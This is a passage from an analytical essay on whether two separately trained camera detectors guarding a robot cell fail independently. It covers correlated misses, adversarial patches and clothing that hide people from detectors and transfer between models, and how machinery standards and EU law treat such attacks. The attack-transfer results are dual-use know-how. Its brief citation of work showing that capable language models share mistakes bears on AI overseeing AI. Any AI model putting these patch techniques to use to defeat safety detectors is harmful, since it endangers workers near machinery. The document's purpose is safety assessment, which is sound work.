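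More light did not always help either. For a dummy in white clothes, the Honda reduced its speed by 95% under moderate road lighting but by only 62% when the lighting was twice as bright. Reflective strips shine most strongly back towards a lamp, so the effect may not occur under a workshop's ceiling lights. It would be worth testing on a mobile robot that carries a lamp next to its camera.

Researchers call an unaltered image that misleads a network a natural adversarial example. The reflective strips are a similar physical case, because nobody designed them to defeat a braking system. To compare two detectors on such failures, a supplier could collect the cases where detector A misses a person during a representative period and run detector B on the same moments. The share of these cases that B also misses would be A's shared-miss fraction for that period. Picking only the most striking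 failures would be easier but would bias the result, because those are probably more likely to fool both detectors.

### Do better detectors share more of their misses?

The networks in these studies are wrong far more often than would be acceptable in a safety function. If the correlations calculated for Nagao and Machida's detectors, 0.20 to 0.72, also held for two detectors that each miss 1 person in 1,000, they would both miss about 200 to 720 people in a million, compared with the 21 calculated for a shared part of 2%. But the correlations may change as detectors improve.

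The clearest evidence that shared errors might rise as models become more accurate comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a comparison of 349 models. When both models in a pair answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. This held for every pair, and agreement was higher between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a measure that corrects for accuracy, also finds that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of that trend. These results are worrying, but they may not apply to person detectors, because choosing the same wrong answer is different from missing the same person, and language models often learn from much the same text.

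The vision experiments do not show the same pattern. Of the detectors that Nagao and Machida scored individually, the two best, RetinaNet and FCOS, shared 51% of their errors, while the weaker YOLOv8n and SSD shared 72%. The networks of Gottschalk and colleagues were wrong about three times as often on CIFAR10 as on EMNIST, but their errors were similarly correlated on both. Neither comparison tracks the same networks as they improve, so this is weak evidence in either direction.

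The fraction of misses that both detectors share probably depends on which misses the supplier eliminates. Adding training photographs of ordinary scenes may raise it, but adding many of people crouching in shadow could lower it, because both detectors tend to miss those people. Eventually the remaining misses may be mainly people who don't show up clearly in either camera's images. I would then expect the shared fraction to be high, however well the networks had learned.

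A pair of detectors can protect people better even as the fraction of misses they share rises. Suppose each detector improves from 1,000 misses per million people to 100, while the fraction of its misses that the other detector also misses doubles from 30% to 60%. The pair then misses 60 people per million instead of 300.

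## Does a pattern made to fool one detector also fool another?

Reflective strips and crouching workers mislead detectors by accident, whereas an adversarial example is an image altered on purpose to make a network get it wrong. In the robot cell, an adversarial patch printed on a worker's jacket might keep detector A's score for "person" below the threshold, although anyone in the hall could see her. Many such patterns also work against networks they were not computed for, which researchers call transfer. A patch computed for detector A alone might therefore also fool detector B, even though B has different weights.

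### Why the same change can mislead two networks

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the network's answers are wrong. For a picture of a worker, a low score for "person" means a high loss. The loss gradient at that picture lists how much the loss would change if each pixel value increased slightly. Together, these values give the direction in which a small change to the picture raises the loss the most.

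Suppose a small change of size ε follows detector A's gradient exactly. It raises detector B's loss by roughly

ε × |g_B| × cos φ,

where |g_B| is the length of B's gradient, a measure of how sensitive B is, and φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the gradients are at right angles, cos φ is 0 and the change has almost no effect on B. If they point the same way, cos φ is 1, and the change harms B as much as one designed for B.

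In an image of a million numbers, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of around 0.001. Even a cosine of 0.1 between two trained networks would be about a hundred times more than chance. Suppose a change lowers A's score by 0.6, B is equally sensitive, and the cosine is 0.3. If scores responded in proportion, B's score would fall by 0.18. Such partial transfer is most dangerous for people who were already hard to detect. B would still report a worker standing upright, whose score would drop from 0.97 to 0.79, but the score of a worker bending over the table might drop from 0.62 to 0.44, below a threshold of 0.5.

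The formula holds only for small changes, and a patch is a large change, so the formula can't predict how well a given patch will transfer. But it does show that we should look for the reason two gradients would align at all.

In one of the first papers on adversarial examples, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that examples computed for one network often misled networks with other structures, and even networks trained on a different half of the same handwritten digits. They took this as a sign that the examples did not depend on the quirks of one network or training set. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Florian Tramèr and colleagues found that an image can be changed in many independent directions that mislead a network, about 25 in their experiments. The more such directions each network has, the more likely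 two networks are to share some. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2019), by Ambra Demontis and colleagues, related transfer to the alignment of the gradients and the sensitivity of the target, the two quantities in the formula.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that the overlap occurs because images contain faint regularities that people don't notice but that help predict the right label. The researchers altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled them with those wrong classes and trained a new network on the result. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified ordinary images far better than chance, so it had evidently learned something useful from the alterations alone. If photographs of workers contain such regularities, two networks trained on those photographs will probably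 both use the regularities, and a pattern that disrupts them will mislead both networks.

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) proposes an explanation for transfer that complements the older ones. A network usually represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and a change aimed at one disturbs others. Models trained on similar data develop similar overlaps, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) claims only that such overlap is at least one cause of adversarial examples.

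Attacks on more obvious features also transfer, so faint regularities can't be the only shared weakness. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) tested attacks computed for classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. These hardened classifiers relied more on parts of the image that people would also consider meaningful. Attacks computed for them transferred better than attacks computed for ordinary classifiers, presumably because many networks use those parts. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that hardened classifiers became sensitive to the same regions of an image even when their architectures differed, and that attacks transferred well among them but weakly elsewhere. If person detectors behave similarly, hardening both channels in the same way could make each one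 harder to fool but also make any input that still fools one more likely to fool the other.

Transfer also depends on how the attack works. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) compared two kinds of attack on networks that recognise faked images. One transferred mainly between detectors with the same backbone, the part of a network that extracts features from the image. Transfer of the other depended more on shared pretraining and training data. According to the paper, low transfer may reflect a poor match between the source and target models, and doesn't prove that the target is robust. So detector B could withstand every pattern computed for detector A and still miss someone wearing a pattern computed for a third network.

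### Separate training is not enough

Most of these explanations come from studies of classifiers, which give one answer per image. A detector is harder to fool because it produces many overlapping candidate boxes for each person. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that a pattern has to suppress all of these boxes, because if it suppresses only the best one, the detector will use another.

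Wu and colleagues also ran the test closest to comparing two separately trained channels. They computed a pattern for the detector YOLOv2, then trained a second YOLOv2 from scratch and tried the pattern on both. They measured average precision, which summarises how many people a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right across all thresholds. Without a patch, the original scored 63.6% and the retrained copy 62.7%. With the pattern pasted on each person, the scores fell to 10.7% and 7.5%. A comparable plain grey patch left both near 48%, so most of the drop came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body. Retraining gave no protection for YOLOv2 or for Faster R-CNN, an older design that first proposes regions of the image and then classifies each one.

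Using a different architecture limited the pattern's effect in only one direction, from Faster R-CNN to YOLO. The YOLOv2 pattern cut the score of one version of Faster R-CNN from 82.2% to 21.5%, slightly lower than the pattern computed for that detector did. But a pattern computed for another version of Faster R-CNN left YOLOv3 at 57.6%, not much below the 65.6% it scored with a plain grey patch.

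Other experiments found less transfer. *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models* (2020) tested patches mounted on a car. Patches made for YOLOv2 failed completely against two R-CNN-family detectors and succeeded only 10.5% to 13.8% of the time against YOLOv3, although all the detectors were trained on the same public photographs. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), attacks transferred between models with similar backbones but not between Faster R-CNN and a transformer-based model that outlines objects. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) cites a similar result for DETR, a family of transformer-based detectors. Attacks transferred easily between DETR variants but much less often to Faster R-CNN.

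*Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) reports the broadest comparison of patches. They computed 280 patches, ten for each of 28 detectors, and tried them on all 28. Patches from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best, and those from YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR transferred worst. Patches from most other families even worked better against YOLO-NAS than its own did. Larger models usually gave patches that transferred better. Demontis and colleagues had found that attacks from simpler models transferred better, but a large detector is not necessarily complex in their sense.

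All 28 detectors were trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs, so the comparison cannot show how much separate training data would help. Bayer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Staff and colleagues that trained detectors on sets with no images in common. Its results suggested that attacks transfer better when two detectors' training data overlap more. This agrees with the explanations based on shared features, and it gives a supplier more reason to collect separate photographs than to retrain on the same ones.

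### Recent patterns that hide people

Four newer studies each test patterns on several detectors. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest transfer of the four. The team used their method, TriPatch, to compute a patch for each of eight detectors, seven from the YOLO family plus Faster R-CNN, and tested every patch on all eight. They counted whatever a detector found in the clean images as the right answer, so every detector's score starts at 100%.

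On the INRIA collection of photographs of people, no combination of patch and detector left a score above 45%. It's less clear which detector each score belongs to, because the table labels its rows as the detectors attacked and its columns as the detectors the patches came from, while the text reverses the two. The text is probably right. If the table's labels were correct, the patch computed for YOLOv2 would have cut YOLOv4's score to 0.08%, while the patch computed for YOLOv4 itself would have cut it only to 18.87%. If the text is right, YOLOv2 was an easy target for every patch, as it was for most of the older patches in the same paper.

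Regardless of the labels, each detector in every pair lost more than half its score when shown a patch made to fool the other. Between YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, the score fell to about 20% in one direction and about 9% in the other. Between YOLOv8 and Faster R-CNN, it fell to 35% and 21%. The cross-detector table has no plain patch for comparison, so it does not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the body.

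Yan and colleagues also had volunteers wear a printed patch 24 centimetres square. They ran 20 trials at each of nine combinations of distance and angle and report high success rates. The volunteers stood only 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres from the camera, so the patch took up a large part of the picture. A worker would normally be much farther from the cameras over a robot cell. The trials varied distance and angle, not the detector, so they don't measure how well a printed patch fools a detector it wasn't made for.

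Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, used a setting more like the robot cell, with cameras mounted above people. Their pattern covers about 85% of the body, and they optimised it on sequences of frames to keep a moving person hidden. They computed one version for YOLOv2 and tested it on rendered images with three newer detectors. YOLOv8n still found 63.81% of people and YOLOv10n found 67.05%, but YOLOv12n, which relies more on attention layers, found 92.38%. With six older patterns, all available in versions for YOLOv2, the three detectors found between 92% and 98% of people. The newer pattern therefore transferred strongly to YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n but hardly at all to YOLOv12n.

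The reported results for Faster R-CNN are hard to reconcile. In one table, the YOLOv2 pattern had a success rate of about 79% against it, but in a separate comparison, patterns from YOLO detectors succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time. The second comparison also shows that patterns can transfer much better in one direction than the other. Patterns computed for a variant of DETR succeeded against YOLO detectors about 74% of the time, but patterns computed for YOLO detectors succeeded against the DETR variant only 16% to 62% of the time.

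Huang and colleagues also printed their pattern on clothes. When people wore a version computed for YOLOv5, that detector missed them in 392 of 525 photographs, or about 75%. In videos, the detection rate was 9% for someone standing, 29% for someone swinging their arms and 36% for someone walking, compared with 100% in ordinary clothes. These figures measure success against the detector the pattern was designed for, so they don't measure transfer to other detectors.

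Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, computed a single pattern for two detectors at once, in the hope of finding weaknesses that a third would share. They used three detectors and tried every pair, which leaves a different one out each time:

| Detector left out | Average precision with the pattern | With a plain white patch |
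|---|---|---|
| SSD | 32% | 52% |
| YOLOv5 | 28% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 34% | 46% |

The pattern clearly lowered the scores of detectors it had not been designed for. YOLOv5 scored 33% against the pattern designed for itself and SSD, and even lower against the pattern designed for the other two detectors. These scores average over all kinds of objects, including cars and furniture, so they are only indirect evidence about people. Zhu and colleagues also placed patches on simulated trucks and photographed printed ones in real scenes, but they show only pictures of those tests and give no success rates.

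An attacker with copies of both networks in the robot cell could compute a pattern that fools both. If a pattern made for one detector also fools the other, the attacker needs a copy of only one network, or of neither if a public detector is similar enough.

Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*. Like Yan and colleagues, they treated each detector's output on clean INRIA images as 100%, but they also measured the effect of a patch of random colours. The table shows the scores for one of their patches, computed for YOLOv2. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

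| Detector | Score with random patch | Score with pattern | Points lost to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 92% | 22% | 70 |
| YOLOv5n (smallest) | 92% | 27% | 64 |
| YOLOv5s | 94% | 38% | 56 |
| YOLOv5m | 97% | 62% | 34 |
| YOLOv5l | 86% | 68% | 19 |
| YOLOv5x (largest) | 88% | 78% | 10 |
| Faster R-CNN | 95% | 69% | 26 |
| DETR | 78% | 49% | 29 |

The pattern transferred almost fully to the smallest YOLOv5 and hardly at all to the largest. DETR's score fell by 51 points, about half, but a random patch alone lowered it by 22. Without this control, the transfer would have seemed considerably stronger than it was.

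For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed their patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures, 2 to 9 metres from the camera. The effect on the original detector was often strong but erratic, and tended to fade with distance. When real people moved and turned, the patches failed in most cases. The team also tried the patches on other detectors in these conditions, but writes that "the transferability results were not good enough to be reported". That statement is probably more informative about the robot cell than many of the digital scores.

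### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement has nothing to do with transfer. Yan and colleagues and Bagley and colleagues both tested an older patch, AdvPatch, against YOLOv2, the detector it was designed for. Both used INRIA images and measured scores relative to clean detections. With the patch, YOLOv2 scored 5.7% in the first study and 25% in the second. Since results for the same method can differ by a factor of four even on its intended detector, differences of that size between transfer results are not surprising. The patch's size and position on the body may account for some of the gap.

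A pattern can lower detection much more when it covers more of the body. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) uses patterns that look like military camouflage. When the researchers pasted one onto each person as a patch, it lowered average precision by 2 to 6 percentage points more than an unoptimised pattern in the same colours. When they fitted the patterns to the clothes of computer-generated people, the drop was 32 to 43 points. The two tests used different images, so coverage may not explain the whole difference. The clothing patterns, all computed for a mid-sized YOLOv10, lowered the average precision of other YOLO models by a mean of 37 points. The drop was smallest, at 18 points, for the large YOLOv9e. Repainting the patterns in other colours removed most of the effect. The tests were digital, so the study doesn't show whether the colours would survive printing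 and factory lighting.

The three newer detectors that Huang and colleagues tested are all the smallest of their kind, and the results of Bagley and colleagues suggest that larger models might have been harder to fool. A supplier of safety equipment could therefore choose a larger network, provided it still ran fast enough.

In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches that were not designed for detectors lowered the scores of five detectors by only 3 to 4 points. With natural noise added to the images, the drop was 16 to 21 points. Noise harms detectors on its own, so the larger drop can't be attributed entirely to transfer.

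Average precision also doesn't reliably show whether a robot would stop. It is calculated across all thresholds, whereas the robot cell uses one. Suppose a pattern lowers everyone's score from 0.9 to 0.4 without causing false alarms. Average precision would stay near 100%, because every person still ranks above the background, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss them all. Average precision can also make a detector look worse than it is at finding people, because it penalises badly drawn boxes. The recall figures from Huang and colleagues come closer to what an assessor needs, because recall is the share of people found.

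The published results are also biased. Most of these researchers set out to build a stronger attack, and they compete on how far they can lower the scores. If other teams also tried their printed patterns on unfamiliar detectors and left out weak results, the literature would overstate physical transfer. On the other hand, all these patterns are early attempts, and Huang and colleagues obtained far more transfer from YOLOv2 to YOLOv8n than older patterns had produced.

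### What two miss rates leave open

The studies score each detector separately, so even accurate miss rates would not show how often both detectors miss the same person. Huang and colleagues found that the pattern made YOLOv8n miss 36% of people and YOLOv10n miss 33%. Out of every 100 people, both detectors could have missed anywhere from 0, if their misses did not overlap, to 33, if YOLOv8n also missed everyone YOLOv10n missed. If the misses were independent, both would miss about 12 in 100 (0.36 × 0.33).

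In general, if one detector misses a fraction a and the other a fraction b,

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both miss) ≤ min(a, b).

The lower limit is above zero only when the two rates add up to more than 100%, because the detectors must then miss some of the same inputs. The table applies the limits to detectors that Huang and colleagues tested, using both of the conflicting results for Faster R-CNN and the upper end of the lower range.

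| Detectors | Separate miss rates | Fewest joint misses | If independent | Most joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv10n | 36% and 33% | 0% | 12% | 33% |
| YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, higher figure | 90% and 79% | 69% | 71% | 79% |
| YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, lower figure | 90% and 30% | 20% | 27% | 30% |

Within the limits, YOLOv10n could have missed anywhere from none to 91% of the people that YOLOv8n missed. An assessor who saw only the two miss rates therefore could not tell whether YOLOv10n was a perfect safeguard or a nearly useless one.

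The true rate at which both detectors fail together is probably above 12%. A printed pattern works better when it faces the camera squarely than when an arm or a fold hides it, and this affects both detectors at the same time. Suppose the pattern is fully visible in half of the images, and in that half one detector misses 72% of people and the other misses 66%. Suppose also that neither misses anyone in the other half. Their overall miss rates are then 36% and 33%, but even if their misses are independent within the first half, both fail in 0.5 × 0.72 × 0.66, or about 24%, of all images. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect for software. Here, the inputs are hard when the pattern is visible.

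Researchers have already run both detectors on the same images, so they could answer this question with almost no extra work by counting the people both detectors missed.

### Missing a person for long enough

A single missed frame rarely keeps the robot moving. If the cell's computers process 25 frames a second and the robot must stop within 0.4 seconds after a worker enters, each detector has ten chances to detect her. The robot keeps moving only if both detectors miss her in all ten frames.

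The miss rate per frame is a poor guide to how often a detector will miss a worker for many frames in a row, because misses in successive frames are rarely independent. If a detector missed 36% of frames at random, it would miss ten in a row in about 4 of every 100,000 entries. If the pattern's success depended on a posture that the worker held throughout, that could rise to 36 of every 100 entries.

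Huang and colleagues measured how long single detectors lose sight of a person. They simulated people crossing an intersection under a camera 4.5 metres high and recorded the longest unbroken run of missed frames for each person. With the pattern computed for YOLOv2, that detector's longest run had a median of about 11 frames and a maximum of about 29. At 25 frames a second, these runs last 0.44 and 1.16 seconds, in which someone walking at 1.6 metres a second would cover about 0.7 and 1.9 metres. AdvReal, another recent pattern, interrupted detection only briefly in the same test.

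Tracking software follows people from one frame to the next and could bridge short gaps in detection, but most trackers depend on a detector. With the pattern, the longest loss rose from 10 to 74 frames for one such tracker and from 8 to 47 for another. It rose only from 6 to 8 frames for a third tracker, which follows a patch of the image without a detector. But this kind of tracker needs the person's starting position, so it could not replace a detector for somebody who had just entered the cell.

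Shorter gaps in detection can prevent a stop if the designer has made the stop rule stricter to avoid false alarms. For example, if a channel sends a stop command only after three detections in a row, a pattern that made the detector miss every third frame would prevent the stop indefinitely, even though the detector still found the worker in two-thirds of the frames.

With two channels, the runs of misses also have to coincide. If detector A misses the worker in frames 1 to 11 and detector B misses her in frames 8 to 18, both miss her only in frames 8 to 11. Under the either-channel-stops rule, detector B would stop the robot in frame 1. Cameras on different sides of the cell could make such mismatches more common. In physical tests of the patterns for YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, Huang and colleagues found that the patterns' success rate fell almost to zero from some angles behind the wearer. A worker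 who turned slowly might be hidden from each camera for several seconds but from both at once for less than a second, depending on where the cameras stood and how much of her clothing carried the pattern.

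## Should a deliberately crafted pattern count in the safety calculation?

Suppose a printed jacket hides its wearer from both detectors on 30% of entries to the robot cell. An assessor who has accepted that the pair misses about 21 people in a million must decide whether the jacket changes that figure. The assessor could ignore the jacket because an attack has no failure rate, which makes it a matter for security specialists, and because people who work beside a robot have no motive to hide from it. But a pattern that fools both networks also shows that they share a weakness, which an ordinary scene might trigger without an attack.

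### Leaving attacks to the security specialists

Machinery standards mostly treat attacks as a separate subject. IEC TS 63074, a 2023 specification, covers security threats that could stop a machine's safety controls from keeping it safe. It draws on IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems that grades protection by the skill, resources and motivation of the attacker it can resist. The grades range from resisting casual meddling to resisting a well-funded team of experts, and assigning one doesn't require an estimate of how many attacks will occur per hour.

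The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, follows the same division. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025) has a clause on cybersecurity for the robot itself, and ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) has one for complete cells. A committee member from the chip maker Analog Devices explains in ELE Times' *The Revised Industrial Robot Safety Standard* that the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and refers to TS 63074. The article calls it "always controversial" whether safety standards should cover cybersecurity.

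It makes sense to keep attacks out of the beta factor, because a failure rate is useful only if next year will be roughly like last year, and an attacker can change that. If somebody publishes a pattern that fools both networks, every cell with those two networks becomes vulnerable on the same day, although no component has aged and no lighting has changed. A failure rate averaged over 20 years would not be accurate for the years before publication or the years after it.

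Passwords, firewalls and signed updates don't stop someone wearing a printed jacket designed to fool the detectors, because the wearer doesn't log in to anything, alter any software or open a cabinet. Wearing the jacket seems closer to physically bypassing the sensor, but the Slovenian edition of TS 63074, published by SIST (2024), states that the specification does not address physical bypass. A safety team could therefore hand the problem to a security team whose guidance doesn't cover it.

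If an attack has no failure rate, the assessor can't add it to the PFH but can't treat its contribution as zero either. A supplier who claims that the second detector protects people against crafted patterns would still need separate evidence for that claim.

### How rare would the pattern have to be?

An assessor who cannot estimate how often people will wear such a pattern can still calculate how rare it would have to be. Let a be the share of demands on which the pattern is present. The joint-miss rate is then a weighted average of the rates with and without it:

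joint misses = (1 − a) × natural joint rate + a × crafted joint rate.

With a β of 2% and single-detector misses of 1 in 1,000, the natural joint rate is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. If the crafted joint rate is 0.3, the pattern alone adds as many joint misses as that when

a × 0.3 = 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so a = 0.00007,

or about 1 demand in 14,000. If people enter the cell 50 times a day on 250 days a year, that is slightly less than one entry a year. Somebody who wore the jacket for a single working day would make 50 such entries. For that year, the pair's average would rise to about 1,200 joint misses per million demands, which is more than the 1,000 that one detector was supposed to miss without any help.

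The table repeats the calculation for a pair that shares 30% of its natural misses.

| Demands with the pattern present | Joint misses per million, β of 2% | Joint misses per million, 30% shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 300 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 24 | 303 |
| 1 in 14,000 | 42 | 321 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 321 | 600 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,021 | 3,297 |

In the right-hand column, the pattern causes as many joint misses as ordinary scenes do when it appears on about 1 demand in 1,000. The more redundancy credit a supplier claims, the rarer the pattern must be for the claim to hold. An assessor who doubts the 2% has less reason to worry about the pattern, because ordinary scenes would be the larger problem.

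In most tests of a single detector, the change would be hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose each detector misses 35% of people who wear the pattern, and the pattern appears in 1 of every 14,000 demands. Each detector's miss rate then rises only from 1,000 to about 1,025 per million, but the fraction of misses shared by both detectors roughly doubles, from 2% to 4%.

The 0.3 is an assumption. It lies near the top of the possible range for the two small YOLO detectors that Huang and colleagues tested, and that range is for single images, not whole entries. With a crafted joint rate of 0.03, the break-even point moves to about 1 demand in 1,400. An attacker with copies of both networks might achieve a rate well above 0.3. The value of a is even less certain, because people choose whether to wear the pattern and may wear it more often once it has worked. The formula therefore cannot predict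 accidents, but it can be used to test a supplier's claim that such patterns are too rare to matter.

### Would anyone in a factory wear one?

A manufacturer could reasonably argue that crafted patterns are a remote possibility, because ISO describes the robot standard's industrial environment as workplaces that exclude the public and admit only working adults. An outsider would first have to get inside. A worker who wears the pattern endangers mainly herself, and she would need some skill to compute it and some luck for it to keep working as she moves and turns. The employer can also issue plain overalls. This argument builds on ISO's description, but ISO does not itself argue from motive.

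The assumption about motive is weak because many workers may want the robot to keep running, even though few want to be hit by it. If clearing a jam stops the arm for 30 seconds and jams occur 20 times a shift, the arm is stopped for ten minutes a shift, which gives workers a reason to tamper with the detectors. A patterned jacket would be an unusually discreet way to do it. A simple built-in test can detect tape over a lens because the picture goes blank, but the jacket leaves every component working properly, so every test passes.

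Tampering with a crafted pattern takes more effort than wedging a switch, so it will probably stay uncommon for a while. But once one person has computed the pattern, anyone with the file can print and use it, including workers in other factories with the same detectors.

Some people might also wear a pattern without thinking about the robot. A visiting technician could own a shirt designed to confuse surveillance cameras and wear it under an open jacket. Neither he nor the cell's designers would have any reason to expect a problem. A dress code helps here because people who aren't trying to defeat the detectors will usually follow it, but it helps less with someone who is.

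The calculation is different for a poster because it stays in view for months. Suppose a patterned safety notice on the cell wall weakens both detectors slightly, so that they jointly miss 1 person in 1,000. That would be a weak attack compared with those in the published experiments. But the pattern is present on every demand, so a is 1 and the pair misses 1,000 people in a million, about 48 times the claimed rate.

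Patterns can also do harm by causing false alarms. A 2019 IEC report, which TS 63074 has since replaced, gives the example of an attack that makes a machine less available and so can lead someone to bypass the safety function. In the robot cell, the arm stops if either detector detects a person, so an attacker can cause stops by fooling only one of them. Adding a second detector with different weaknesses therefore makes false stops easier to cause, although it makes hiding harder because the attacker has to fool both.

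The argument from motive is therefore reasonable for a fenced cell with issued workwear, few visitors and few needless stops, but it needs an estimate of how often crafted patterns would appear. To keep the joint misses they cause below a tenth of the natural ones at a β of 2%, they can appear on no more than about 1 demand in 140,000. At 12,500 demands a year, that is about one entry in 11 years, which a plant manager would find hard to guarantee.

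### Do ordinary scenes trigger the same weakness?

Even if nobody attacks the cell, a crafted pattern that fools both networks might be a warning that they could also fail together by chance. If Ilyas and colleagues are right about the faint regularities that networks share, dust, glare or an unusual posture might accidentally disrupt the same regularities as a crafted pattern. This position comes from research on networks, not from the machinery standards, and it depends on whether crafted and natural failures share causes.

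For random noise, the evidence is good. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), by Nicolas Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues, connects the two with some geometry. Think of an image as a point, with a boundary nearby that separates the images a network gets right from those it gets wrong. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and suppose that 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary. If the boundary is roughly flat, its distance from the image follows from the normal distribution:

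d = 2.33 × σ.

The noise is far longer than that. In an image of a million numbers, its typical length is σ × √1,000,000, or 1,000σ, but nearly all of that length runs along the boundary and has no effect. A change made straight toward the boundary can therefore be about 430 times smaller than the noise and still cause an error. Ford and colleagues found that the nearest errors in real image classifiers were about as far away as this reasoning predicts. So a network that occasionally fails in noise can also be fooled by tiny crafted changes, and both kinds of failure cross the same boundary.

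A dim corner of the robot cell, where the camera produces grainy pictures, resembles this case, but a worker crouching behind a pallet does not, because her posture and visibility differ from those of people in the training photographs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), Rohan Taori and colleagues report discouraging results for that kind of failure. They tested 204 classifiers and found that resistance to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, brought little or no resistance to natural shifts such as newly collected photographs. If one weakness caused both kinds of failure, fixing it should have helped with both.

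Patterns not designed to fool a detector also seem to do little harm. In the experiments of Bagley and colleagues, a patch of random colours lowered YOLOv2's score far less than the computed pattern did. The two patches covered the same kind of area, so the larger drop came mostly from the computed pattern's arrangement of colours, which a textile designer would be very unlikely to produce by chance. This is evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that ordinary clothing would sooner or later contain something like an adversarial patch.

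Training detectors on the same photographs seems to increase both the transfer of attacks (Staff and colleagues) and the correlation of natural errors (Gottschalk and colleagues), which gives some indirect support for a common cause. But using different architectures often limited transfer, while it made almost no difference to the correlation of natural errors.

These experiments measure either how well attacks transfer between detectors or how much the detectors' natural misses overlap. A direct test would measure both on the same pairs of person detectors. A supplier could train a dozen networks, which make 66 pairs, and record each pair's shared-miss fraction in ordinary factory scenes and its joint-miss rate under patches. If the pairs with the highest joint-miss rates under patches also share the most natural misses, a quick patch test could help screen out bad pairs. If the two rankings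 are unrelated, patch tests would only measure a pair's vulnerability to attacks.

Until someone runs that test, transfer is best treated as evidence against a supplier's claim that separate training is enough to make two networks independent. Independent weaknesses would rarely line up so well that one printed pattern defeats both networks. If one does, the assessor should ask for measured joint misses on natural scenes. The rate at which both networks miss under attack can't replace that measurement, because a rate of 0.3 is compatible with a natural shared-miss fraction of 2% or of 60%. A failed transfer test doesn't show independence either, since two networks that respond differently to every known patch may both miss a worker in an unlit corner.

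### What European law requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation contains two requirements on interference that will apply from January 2027. The first requires manufacturers to protect software and data that are critical for compliance against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software. A patterned jacket doesn't change the software or the networks' weights. The camera picture, which a lawyer might argue is critical data, still accurately shows what is in front of the lens. The consultancy IBF Solutions reported that EN 50742, a planned standard for this requirement, had reached its final vote.

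The requirement on control systems fits better. Where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, these systems must withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". The manufacturer of a fenced cell could therefore argue for a lighter assessment than the manufacturer of a robot in a public hall. A worker who hides from the detectors to avoid a stop is not obviously a third party or malicious. But manufacturers must also allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse, which the Regulation defines as unintended use that may result from readily predictable human behaviour. Hiding from detectors that keep interrupting the work seems to meet that definition.

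Following the robot standard may not be enough to show compliance. The annex to CEN's *EN ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025) relates the standard to the 2006 Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces. The committee member writing in ELE Times is unsure whether the standard already needs an update for the new law.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against outsiders who exploit their weaknesses, including, where appropriate, through measures against inputs designed to make a model err. An adversarial patch fits that description almost exactly. The same article deals separately with errors and faults, and suggests technical redundancy as a way to make systems robust against them. A manufacturer could not assume that a second network installed to handle faults also protects against attacks.

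However, Article 15 no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation to a part of the AI Act's annex covered by only a few of the Act's articles, not including Article 15. Instead, the Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act's section on high-risk systems, which includes Article 15, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the move is to avoid overlap between the two laws. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, manufacturers should in principle not need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

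*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved, not dropped. That fairly describes the plan, but the new requirements do not exist yet. From January 2027 until they apply, which may take more than 18 months, a notified body examining the robot cell will have to rely on the general wording about malicious attempts and misuse. If the Commission then copies Article 15 closely, the supplier will have to consider crafted inputs for each detector, but that wording would not require anyone to count the people both detectors miss.

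## Which differences between channels reduce shared misses, and can one channel check the other?

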